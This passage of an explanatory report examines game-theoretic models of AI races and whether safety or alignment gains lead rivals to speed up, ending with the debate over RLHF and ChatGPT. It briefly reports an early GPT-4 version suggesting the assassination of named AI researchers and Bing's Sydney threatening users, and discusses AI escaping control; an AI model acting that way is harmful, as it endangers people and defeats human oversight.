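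If researchers cut the chance of losing control from 50% to 10%, the builder becomes eager to go ahead, but the rival has almost as much reason to stop it as before. Threats of sabotage then have to restrain the builder, because its fear of losing control no longer does. If those threats fail, the result is faster development, an attack, or both. The rival would be much less afraid if it could trust the builder not to dominate it. If its loss from domination were 10 instead of 80, the same improvement in control would reduce its expected loss from 55 to 19. Verifying how a country uses its AI could therefore reassure a rival in a way that alignment alone can't.

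In September 2026, governments seemed to fear both losing control of AI and letting a rival get ahead, but only the second fear affected how fast they wanted to go. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that President Xi Jinping had warned in June of a "loss of control" over AI. His government still rejected calls to slow down, and one China scholar told CBS that Beijing saw them as an American attempt to assert dominance. U.S. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing AI safeguards into law would mean losing the race to China.

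## In a race, how much of a safety gain do rivals give back?

A government or company that fears its rivals more than it fears an accident may respond to better safety methods by going faster. The single company in Trammell's model took more risk because it wanted more of the technology. A competitor has another reason to take more risk, since going faster may also stop a rival from winning.

### How much safety a lead can buy

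Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain level of skill and chooses how careful to be, but being more careful slows it down. The fastest team wins, and its level of care determines whether its AI causes a disaster that harms everyone.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and every percentage point of safety costs a team one point of progress. The leader is 20 points ahead. If the AI is safe, the team that built it gets 100 and the other gets 50. If there is a disaster, both get nothing. The leader can then afford to give its AI a 40% chance of being safe. To overtake, the follower would have to settle for a chance of just under 20%, which is worth just under 20 to it. Staying behind is worth 40% of 50, which is also 20, so it has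 no reason to overtake. If the leader took any more care, the follower would cut corners and win. In general,

leader's safety = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 100%. Enmity is the share of the prize that a team loses if its rival wins, which is 0.5 here. If losing were as bad as a disaster, enmity would be 1, and the leader could afford only 20% safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and more enmity between them can make the race more dangerous, and that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities. However, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work in which publishing that information usually reduces risk, except when a team can almost guarantee victory by cutting corners.

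How rivals respond to a safety breakthrough depends on the kind of breakthrough. Suppose researchers halve the progress a team must give up for each point of safety, from one point to half a point. The leader then uses its 20-point lead to get twice as much safety as before, without giving back any of the gain, and the chance that its AI is safe rises from 40% to 80%.

Suppose they instead find a free fix that makes any team's AI 10 points safer. The follower can now take less care and go faster, so the leader has to do the same. The rivals give back the whole gain, and the leader's AI ends up 40% safe again. A free fix worth 30 points would raise its safety, but only to 50%. Some of that gain would remain because the follower would have no more care of its own to give up.

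### When a safety gain backfires

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (2022) study a race between states. A state can deploy a risky technology now or wait until it can make the technology safer, but if it waits, its rival may deploy first. They find that if rivals are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer does less good than expected and may do harm.

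In a simple example, two states can each deploy a cautious or a bold version of a technology. The first deployment ends the race, either in victory or in a disaster in which each state loses 100. If both choose the cautious version, each has an even chance of going first, and the risk of disaster is 2%. A state that chooses the bold version against a cautious rival always goes first. A state whose rival wins loses 20 if the two are moderate rivals and 60 if they are bitter enemies.

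While both sides are cautious, a moderate rival has a 2% chance of losing 100 and a 49% chance of losing 20, so its expected loss is 11.8. If it switches to the bold version, it loses only if there is a disaster, so it will switch once the bold version's risk falls below 11.8%. A bitter enemy has more to fear from losing the race, so it will switch once the risk falls below 31.4%. The other side then switches too, because staying cautious would mean certain defeat without making a disaster any less likely.

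| Risk of the bold version | Total risk between moderate rivals | Total risk between bitter enemies |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 2% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |

Cutting the bold version's risk from 20% to 10% makes a race between moderate rivals five times as dangerous, because they switch to the bold version. The same cut halves the danger between bitter enemies, who were already using the bold version. Safety gains therefore start to reduce the total risk sooner between enemies, although their race is never safer than the moderate rivals' race.

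Trammell's company always benefited from a safety gain, because it could have carried on as before, but the moderate rivals don't always benefit. When the bold version's risk falls to 10%, each state's expected loss rises from 11.8 to 19, because both now choose the bold version, which is still riskier than the cautious one, and neither gains an advantage. The table assumes that each state stays cautious as long as it expects the other to. It also exaggerates the jump in risk, because real states could choose something between the two versions.

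Modeling Cooperation, a research group, worked with Trager on a web app that lets people explore a related model of AI companies. In one scenario, researchers discover how to make AI systems much safer with little loss of performance and tell every company. A few years later, the systems on the market are as dangerous as before, because the companies have used the discovery to build more capable ones. Risk falls only once more performance would cost the companies too much, a limit similar to the cap in Trammell's model.

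In this model, a safety gain can also increase the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. That would require the improvement to work at every level of performance and the winner to depend on performance in a particular way. A more realistic worry is that rivals give back part or all of the gain.

### A race between three laboratories

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled a race between three AI laboratories in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory puts 50% of its computing power into making AI more capable and 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. With this split, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan took both figures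 from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations, not estimates.

The hazard rate at any moment is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard (from systems in use), k is the step hazard (from training stronger ones), and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the starting level adds about 1.03 to S, which reduces the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down gives this knowledge more time to build up.

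A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories ruins them all. If they survive, they compete for a prize that makes up half of the industry's value at the end of the race. A laboratory that finishes a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the prize.

These incentives make each laboratory reluctant to slow down. If a common rule set one speed for everyone, waiting another month would be worthwhile if it cut the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing laboratory will wait only if the cut is at least about 8.3 points. The laboratory ignores the danger to the other two, which accounts for about 0.5 points of the difference. The other 7.5 points arise because a delay reduces its chance of winning the prize.

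Gan then made safety research more productive, so that the same effort produced more knowledge.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if speed stays the same | Computing power for capability research in the race | Risk after laboratories respond | Share of the gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 75% | 50% | 75% | none |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
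| Twice as high | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

The laboratories speed up because better safety research leaves less danger, so waiting another month removes less of it. In the last row they can't go any faster, because they already spend everything except the 5% for safety on capability research.

Less productive safety research can speed up the race too. At three quarters of the starting productivity, the laboratories also put 95% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk rises to 89%. They then learn too little by waiting to justify the delay. A safety method can therefore slow a race if people have to spend time developing it, even though the laboratories speed up once it becomes very effective.

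Laboratories also give back roughly a quarter of the safety gain when they are forced to do more safety research. When Gan raised safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, capability research rose from 50% to 75%, and the risk fell from 75% to 53.6%. Gan's equations imply that the risk would have fallen to about 46% if capability research had stayed at 50%.

In that example, the laboratories leave no computing power for their customers, because in the model they earn no income from customers during the race. Real companies need that income, so they might not speed up as much. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studied a single laboratory whose regulator moves computing power from customers to safety research and keeps capability research on schedule. The risk falls from 75% to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would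 have received during that period. Holding the speed fixed thus reduces the risk slightly more than the 25% requirement does in the race, and customers lose far less.

One laboratory can reduce the risk only a little by slowing down alone. If the industry set a single speed to maximize its combined value, it would put 0.06% of its computing power into capability research, and the risk would be about 6%. It would still finish in 69 months, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. If only one laboratory cuts its share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction that a single industry-wide speed would achieve.

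The risk also rises with the number of competitors. Two laboratories would put 11% of their computing power into capability research, with a risk of 53%, while four would put in 95%, with a risk of 81%. If all the laboratories immediately published everything they learnt about making AI more capable, they would slow to their pace under the common rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, laboratories would keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use the published ones.

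The finding that laboratories give back 26% to 34% of a safety gain is a worked example rather than a forecast. Like the other numbers here, it depends on assumptions that nobody has been able to check, including how productive safety research is. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories would put 50% of their computing power into capability research, and then chose how much a head start matters so that the model would produce that figure. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it by 21 points instead of 69.

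Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. Audits could still reduce the risk by getting laboratories to do more or better safety research, but the laboratories would give back part of the gain. When 25% of computing power goes to safety, the risk is 53.6% in a race and 4.1% under a common rule on speed. The model can't show whether the audits would improve safety research.

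### Cheaper computing and the safety tax

Governments can also influence a race by making computing power cheaper or more expensive. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with computing power. θ (theta) measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. AI researchers call the extra resources needed to build a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one the "safety tax".

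When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes the race more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β, and safer if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so α/β is 1, and a fall in the price of computing power leads a developer to double the amount it uses for each purpose. If its odds of avoiding a disaster were 4:1 (an 80% chance), they fall to about 2.8:1 (74%) if θ is 2, and rise to about 5.7:1 (85%) if θ is zero.

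A safety method that works as well on very capable systems as on weak ones would lower θ. It would make each system safer, and it could also make cheap computing power improve safety instead of reducing it. Governments would then lose a safety argument for keeping chips expensive, so this kind of control could lead to policies that speed up development, even if no company became more reckless.

The value of θ probably varies between products. Jensen and colleagues suggest it may be low or even negative for self-driving cars, because few people would buy a capable car that wasn't safe.

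A government could also subsidize one developer. If the subsidy is large enough, the developer can win without cutting corners, and the risk of disaster approaches zero. A smaller subsidy can make the race more dangerous, because the added performance makes safety harder to achieve. Even a large subsidy may fail if the developer wants more performance for its own sake and not only to win.

Jensen and colleagues find that helping the more careful developer works reliably only in some cases. Suppose one developer thinks safety is difficult, the other thinks it is easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Helping the worried developer is then the better choice if the two disagree strongly, but often the worse one if they disagree only a little.

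If the developers disagree instead about how bad a disaster would be, it is often safer to help the less worried one. A lead gives that developer less reason to cut corners, and the more worried one won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. These results come from solving the model for many sets of numbers, not from a general proof.

### Do people cut corners when they fall behind?

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a lagging state usually doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But if the states are bitter enemies and the laggard is close behind, it will cut corners to win. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, so an even race can be safer than one with a narrow gap.

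*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The study recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each person played a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more points. A game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or both won 50 if they were level.

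A player who won or tied could lose everything to a setback. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Even in the 90% group, it was tempting to choose Unsafe at least once. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each gets 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, she wins with 110.4 points but has a 10% chance of losing them, so she can expect about 99. If both choose Unsafe in every round, each can expect only about 7.

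Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But the two groups behaved almost identically, differing by only 0.03 standard deviations. People who took more risks in a separate gambling task also didn't choose Unsafe significantly more often.

The researchers added the 10% group later. It differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. A figure caption reports more Unsafe choices in the high-risk groups, while the signs of the main statistical estimates indicate fewer. If the estimates are right, players took more risks when the technology was safer, as the theory of risk compensation predicts.

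The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. In a real race, one company's decision to cut corners could lead its rivals to do the same. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the opponent's choice may not have caused the player's.

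The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left each player's first choice out of the analysis. If a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, the estimate instead pointed towards more risk-taking by players who were ahead.

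A setback in the experiment also harmed only the player who suffered it. If one side's accident could ruin both, players would have more reason to worry about a reckless opponent. They might respond by slowing down or by trying to win first.

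## Can the fear of losing control stop a race?

When an accident on either side would ruin both, winning a race may not be worth the risk. Suppose two countries could each build an AI system that might escape everyone's control. If neither builds it, nothing changes. The country that builds it first gains 60 if it keeps control, and the other loses 80. If the builder loses control, each country loses 200. If both race, each has an even chance of being first.

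With a 10% risk of losing control, the expected results are as follows, with A's result before B's.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −92, 34 |
| A races | 34, −92 | −29, −29 |

A does better by racing no matter what B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get −29, although both would have preferred 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop doesn't help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

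With a 30% risk, the results change.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −116, −18 |
| A races | −18, −116 | −67, −67 |

A now wants to stop if B stops. If B races, A still wants to race, because the danger then exists anyway and A would rather not be dominated as well. Each country will therefore stop if it is confident enough that the other will. This is a coordination problem, also known as a trust dilemma.

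In this example, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a trust dilemma once the risk passes about 23%. Beyond that point, a higher risk makes it easier to stop. At a 30% risk, a country should stop if it thinks the other is at least 73% likely to stop. That threshold falls to 33% at a 50% risk.

Better control can therefore undo an agreement, which is the kind of harm Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warned of. If two countries have stopped because the risk is 30%, and engineers cut it to 10%, both will start racing and be worse off.

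Rivals are rarely so evenly matched. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a racing country has a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, while a country that pauses takes full care but may still win. Suppose the winner takes everything and one country is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both take equal care. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. The model's formulas imply that this happens when a disaster is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, because the leader then has enough to lose to hold back but the laggard doesn't. Above that range, both pause.

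### Racing and pacing

Real developers can also slow down without stopping. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would advance their technology no faster than safety research progressed, without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the highest level of capability people can currently handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold, but above it there is a constant risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means staying at the threshold, and so developing at speed g.

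Before any disaster, a firm earns

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

so α measures how much its own progress adds to its profits, and β how much its rival's progress takes away. The firm discounts future profits at a rate r. If both firms start at the threshold and pace forever, each firm's future profits are worth

1 / (r − g(α − β))

times its current profit. If both race forever and the hazard rate is λ, they are worth

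1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is at least as good as racing for both firms if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Below this cutoff, pacing can't last, because either firm could do better by racing, however its rival responded.

If λ is above a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, a firm in the lead at the threshold is better off slowing down even if its rival never does. By slowing from full speed to g, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard until its rival catches up.

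The two cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. When both slow down, each gives up some of its own growth but loses less to the other's progress.

In an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and ten-year units of time, a racing firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 20% a year, and the firm discounts the future at 30% a year. The cutoffs are hazards of 0.5 and 1 per unit of time, or 5% and 10% a year.

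| Hazard rate λ | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Value of racing, in years of current profit | Value of pacing | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26% | 4.3 | 4.0 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.9 | 59% | 3.4 | 4.0 | Either |
| 1.2 | 70% | 3.1 | 4.0 | Pacing, but not racing |

A 26% chance of ruin within ten years isn't enough to make these firms hold back. At a hazard of 0.9, they face a trust dilemma, in which both prefer pacing but each will race if it expects the other to. They can keep pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other starts racing.

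If the danger grows as the firms move further past the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the growing hazard.

### Two kinds of better control

Some improvements in control, such as better containment, make it less dangerous to run ahead of the safety threshold. If such an improvement cuts the hazard from 0.9 to 0.3, two firms that were pacing start racing. Development goes twice as fast, and the chance of disaster within ten years rises from zero to 26%. The firms gain, like the company in Trammell's model, because racing is now worth 4.3 years of profit, up from the 4.0 they got by pacing.

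Another way is to make the threshold advance faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.3 now lies between them, so firms that could only race before can also settle on pacing. At this speed, pacing is worth 4.5 years of profit, compared with 4.3 for racing. Firms have less reason to run ahead of safety research when it advances almost as fast as they do.

More generally, pacing is possible if

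λ / (1 − g) ≥ α − β

A safety method that lowers the hazard and speeds up the threshold can therefore help or hurt. Cutting the hazard from 0.9 to 0.3 makes pacing impossible if g stays at 0.5, but pacing remains possible if g rises to at least 0.7.

Faster safety progress can either slow the technology down or speed it up. It lets racing firms slow from full speed to 80% of it, but firms that were already pacing will speed up from 50% to 80%. In both cases they avoid the disaster. However, faster safety progress doesn't guarantee that firms will choose pacing. If the hazard starts at zero and grows with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close g comes to full speed.

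The model takes g as given. Real companies do much of the safety research themselves, so a race might pull researchers away from it and slow the threshold down. The model also has only two firms, so it doesn't cover whether pacing would continue if a third entered.

Greater danger can make a company less willing to stop if the danger would remain after it stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider a permanent risk from technology that already exists. Suppose a company discounts the future at 5% a year, and another year of development would add 10% to its profits and one percentage point to the permanent yearly risk. If the yearly risk is now 1%, the extra point lowers the value of its future profits by about 1/(5 + 1), or 17%, which is more than the 10% gain, so the company stops. If the yearly risk is already 15%, the loss is only about 1/(5 + 15), or 5%, so it continues.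 Making existing systems safer would give such a company more to lose by continuing, and so more reason to stop.

### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. A company in a prisoner's dilemma could honestly say the same, so their statements don't show that they face a trust dilemma. They face one only if each company would still want to pause once it was sure that the others had.

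A company needs to see what its rivals are doing, but AI companies often use a new model internally before they release it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that learn of each other's progress only when a model is released. A company that secretly races can build up a lead before its rival responds, so a long delay before release can make pacing impossible.

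The greater the danger, the longer the delay the firms can tolerate. With the original numbers and g = 0.5, a hazard of 0.6 allows pacing only if models come out within about ten and a half months. A hazard of 0.9 allows a delay of about six years, and at 1.2 pacing is possible whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work. In the model, hidden systems cause no harm before release. If they can in reality, evaluators would also help spot danger early.

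In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops developing the technology can't start again. The danger comes from development, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, they race until the hazard matches the rate at which further progress would raise a firm's own profits. Either firm can then safely stop, because the other will see this and prefer to stop too.

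Stopping first is riskier when news of it travels slowly, because the rival keeps racing until it finds out. In one example, a year of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster. The firms in that example always stop eventually unless news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, in which case they could race forever.

That result assumes each firm is certain that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm suspects its rival would never stop. Faster news can then do harm. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes three years on average, two rational firms can still agree to stop at the same moment. If it takes one year, they will race until disaster strikes, because each would rather keep going until it sees that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first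 can be worthwhile because a rational rival will soon follow, but the firms may still fail to stop.

The firms fall into this trap only because they trust each other so little. If each thought there was a 50% chance that the other was rational, stopping first could be worthwhile as long as news took less than about seven years to arrive. These periods depend on the extreme danger in the example, so they don't show how quickly real inspectors would have to work.

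### Knowing how far a rival has got

An inspector who checks whether a rival has stopped may also find out how advanced it is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied how this knowledge affects two states racing for a dangerous military technology. The race works as in *Racing to the Precipice*, except that the faster state doesn't always win.

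States that discover they are far apart can relax, since cutting corners is unlikely to change who wins. States that discover they are close may cut safety drastically. Which effect matters more depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the model, a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

where the lead can be negative and m measures decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 20. In one example, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities as long as m is below about 6, when the same lead gives a 65% chance.

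Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States learned that it was narrowly behind, hurried its own delayed project, and, after a failed attempt, reached orbit four months after Sputnik. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race, though few of its rivals could have raced anyway.

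The missile race fits the model less well. Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The model predicts that a state that believes this will take more risks. By 1961 the Americans knew that they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union only 4, yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Most of the build-up came after the Americans had corrected their mistake, so bad information can't have been the only cause.

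If a race is close and a small lead would decide it, inspectors could report only whether each side is keeping to an agreed limit. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models would then have the information they need, but neither side would learn that it might win by taking a little less care.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want a crash programme like the Manhattan Project to build superintelligence before China does. They assume that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat any other country, and that states care above all about their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions and argue that these are reasons not to race.

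Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they argue that rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Superintelligence could give such an advantage only if its abilities improved very suddenly, since otherwise rivals would keep up. But a sudden improvement would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions, and the United States might then lose the democracy it had raced to protect.

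Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

Better alignment would reduce only one of the three dangers, the loss of control. The fear of war and the threat to democracy would remain. But the threat to democracy may do little to restrain the people who decide whether to race if they expect to be in charge.

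Katzke and Futerman also explain how a state that fears extinction might still race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States holds back. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China building the system was below 10%. If better control cut the American risk to 2%, that threshold would also fall to 2%.

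Inspections might provide some of that assurance. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about them because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That expectation is doubtful because the companies that build the most advanced AI also sell it to the public. An inspector, and even the company itself, may be unable to tell whether a model in training is the company's next product or a superintelligence.

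### Disagreement, impatience and other people's losses

Fear may also fail to stop a race because the racers disagree about the danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms know the hazard. Suppose instead that one believes it is 0.3 and the other 0.9, with g at 0.5. The optimist expects to gain by racing, so it won't keep pacing. Once the optimist is ahead of the threshold, the pessimist can't remove the danger by slowing down and would only lose profits, so it races too, even if its estimate of the hazard is right.

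Two kinds of research could make pacing possible. The first would convince the optimist that the hazard is 0.9, and it would work even if the technology got no safer. The second would raise g to 0.8. Even a firm that believed the hazard was 0.3 would then prefer pacing, so the two firms could cooperate while still disagreeing about the hazard.

How heavily firms discount the future matters when the danger builds up over time, but it doesn't affect the cutoffs if the hazard is constant. For example, with g at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the result depends on the discount rate if the yearly hazard starts at zero and rises by about 3.2 percentage points with each year of racing.

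| Discount rate a year | Effective hazard a year | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12.6% | Pacing, but not racing |
| 30% | 9.0% | Either |
| 70% | 4.7% | Racing, but not permanent pacing |

The most impatient firm gives little weight to the years when racing would be most dangerous. A start-up about to run out of money or a government facing an election might think this way.

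Firms also have less reason to hold back if they expect to survive the disaster. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9, but a disaster puts the firms out of business only half the time and otherwise leaves their profits untouched. The hazard to their profits is then 0.45, below the lower cutoff of 0.5, so they race.

Even when a disaster would certainly ruin them, the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else. At a hazard of 0.3, each firm gains about four months of current profit by racing instead of pacing, while the public faces a 26% chance of disaster within ten years.

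## Does making AI more obedient speed up its development and use?

Training an AI system to do what people want also makes it a better product, because an assistant that follows only half its instructions is of little use, however much knowledge it has. A lot of alignment work therefore doesn't fit the usual assumption in models of AI races that safety and capability compete for the same time or computing power.

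Guest and colleagues describe several ways alignment work could speed up AI. It can make existing systems more useful, so they earn more money for training the next ones and give researchers more help building them. It can also make a company willing to release a system, or to use it for more tasks, because less is likely to go wrong. A successful product also attracts investors and rivals. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's parent company reportedly declared a "code red" and put far more effort into AI products.

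Alignment research also sometimes produces ideas for more capable systems. For example, research into how AI models work internally inspired a method for handling longer texts. Guest and colleagues suspect that such accidental contributions add little, since many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

### Training from human feedback

The best-known case began with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Language models first learn to predict the next word in text from the internet. They learn a great deal this way, but a model asked a question may continue with more questions, as a web page might, instead of answering.

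In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to give answers that the second model scored highly. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT.

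The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Obedience mattered more to them than a hundredfold increase in size, and a smaller model is also much cheaper to run. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given examples of good answers to copy. On tasks such as summarizing a text, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

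The training also made the model worse at some standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax" and warn that companies may not adopt a method that has a high one. They removed most of the loss by mixing some of the original training back in. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to use the method, whatever it thought about the long-term dangers of AI.

Obedience and safety can conflict, however. When the researchers told InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When a tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating leading AI researchers and named them. OpenAI never planned to release that version, and before releasing GPT-4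 it trained the model to disobey users who made harmful requests.

If the developer itself has bad intentions, better alignment removes a reason for it to hold back. A government that wants to use AI for mass surveillance might hesitate if the system could turn against it or fail at a bad moment.

### How much time did it save?

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with human feedback. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application yet. People who had worked on AI safety began to argue about whether they had helped cause the boom.

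Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He guessed that his work there from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He argued that companies could have fixed many of the same problems in cruder ways, and that the more valuable RLHF became, the more likely somebody was to develop it. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and few people had noticed how good language models had become, so it would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations.

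Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post. He guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. He put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano accepted that this was possible, and estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka expected the extra money to matter three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building very general systems.

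Both men were guessing, and we can't tell from the history who was right, because OpenAI changed several things at once. ChatGPT was free, had a simple chat window, and ran on a better model than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison that bears on part of the dispute. In 73% of cases, their contractors preferred InstructGPT to a version that had only learned to imitate examples. This suggests that imitation was not quite as good a substitute as Christiano thought, though more and better examples might have narrowed the gap. But these preferences don't show how many people would have signed up for a chatbot, or how much investors would have spent.

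Habryka found further support in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened and insulted its users. He believed, based on another forum user's guess, that Microsoft had not trained it with RLHF. He called the result "economically unviable", but Microsoft kept the chatbot running after limiting the length of conversations.

Another reply to Christiano, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, argued that even a small speed-up matters because early progress compounds. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind answered that this is wrong if progress is exponential. Suppose AI capability doubles every year, and a discovery raises it by 5% today. The resulting gap in capability keeps growing, but every later level arrives the same 26 days sooner, whether it would have taken one year to reach or ten.

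Christiano's estimate of a few days could be too low if better AI speeds up further progress more than it assumes, either because useful products greatly increase investment or because AI systems soon do much of the work of building their successors. Suppose the growth rate of capability rises in proportion to capability, and some very advanced level is ten years away. A 5% gain in capability now would bring that level almost six months closer. The same gain made when the level is only two years away would save about one month.

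### When partial safety does harm

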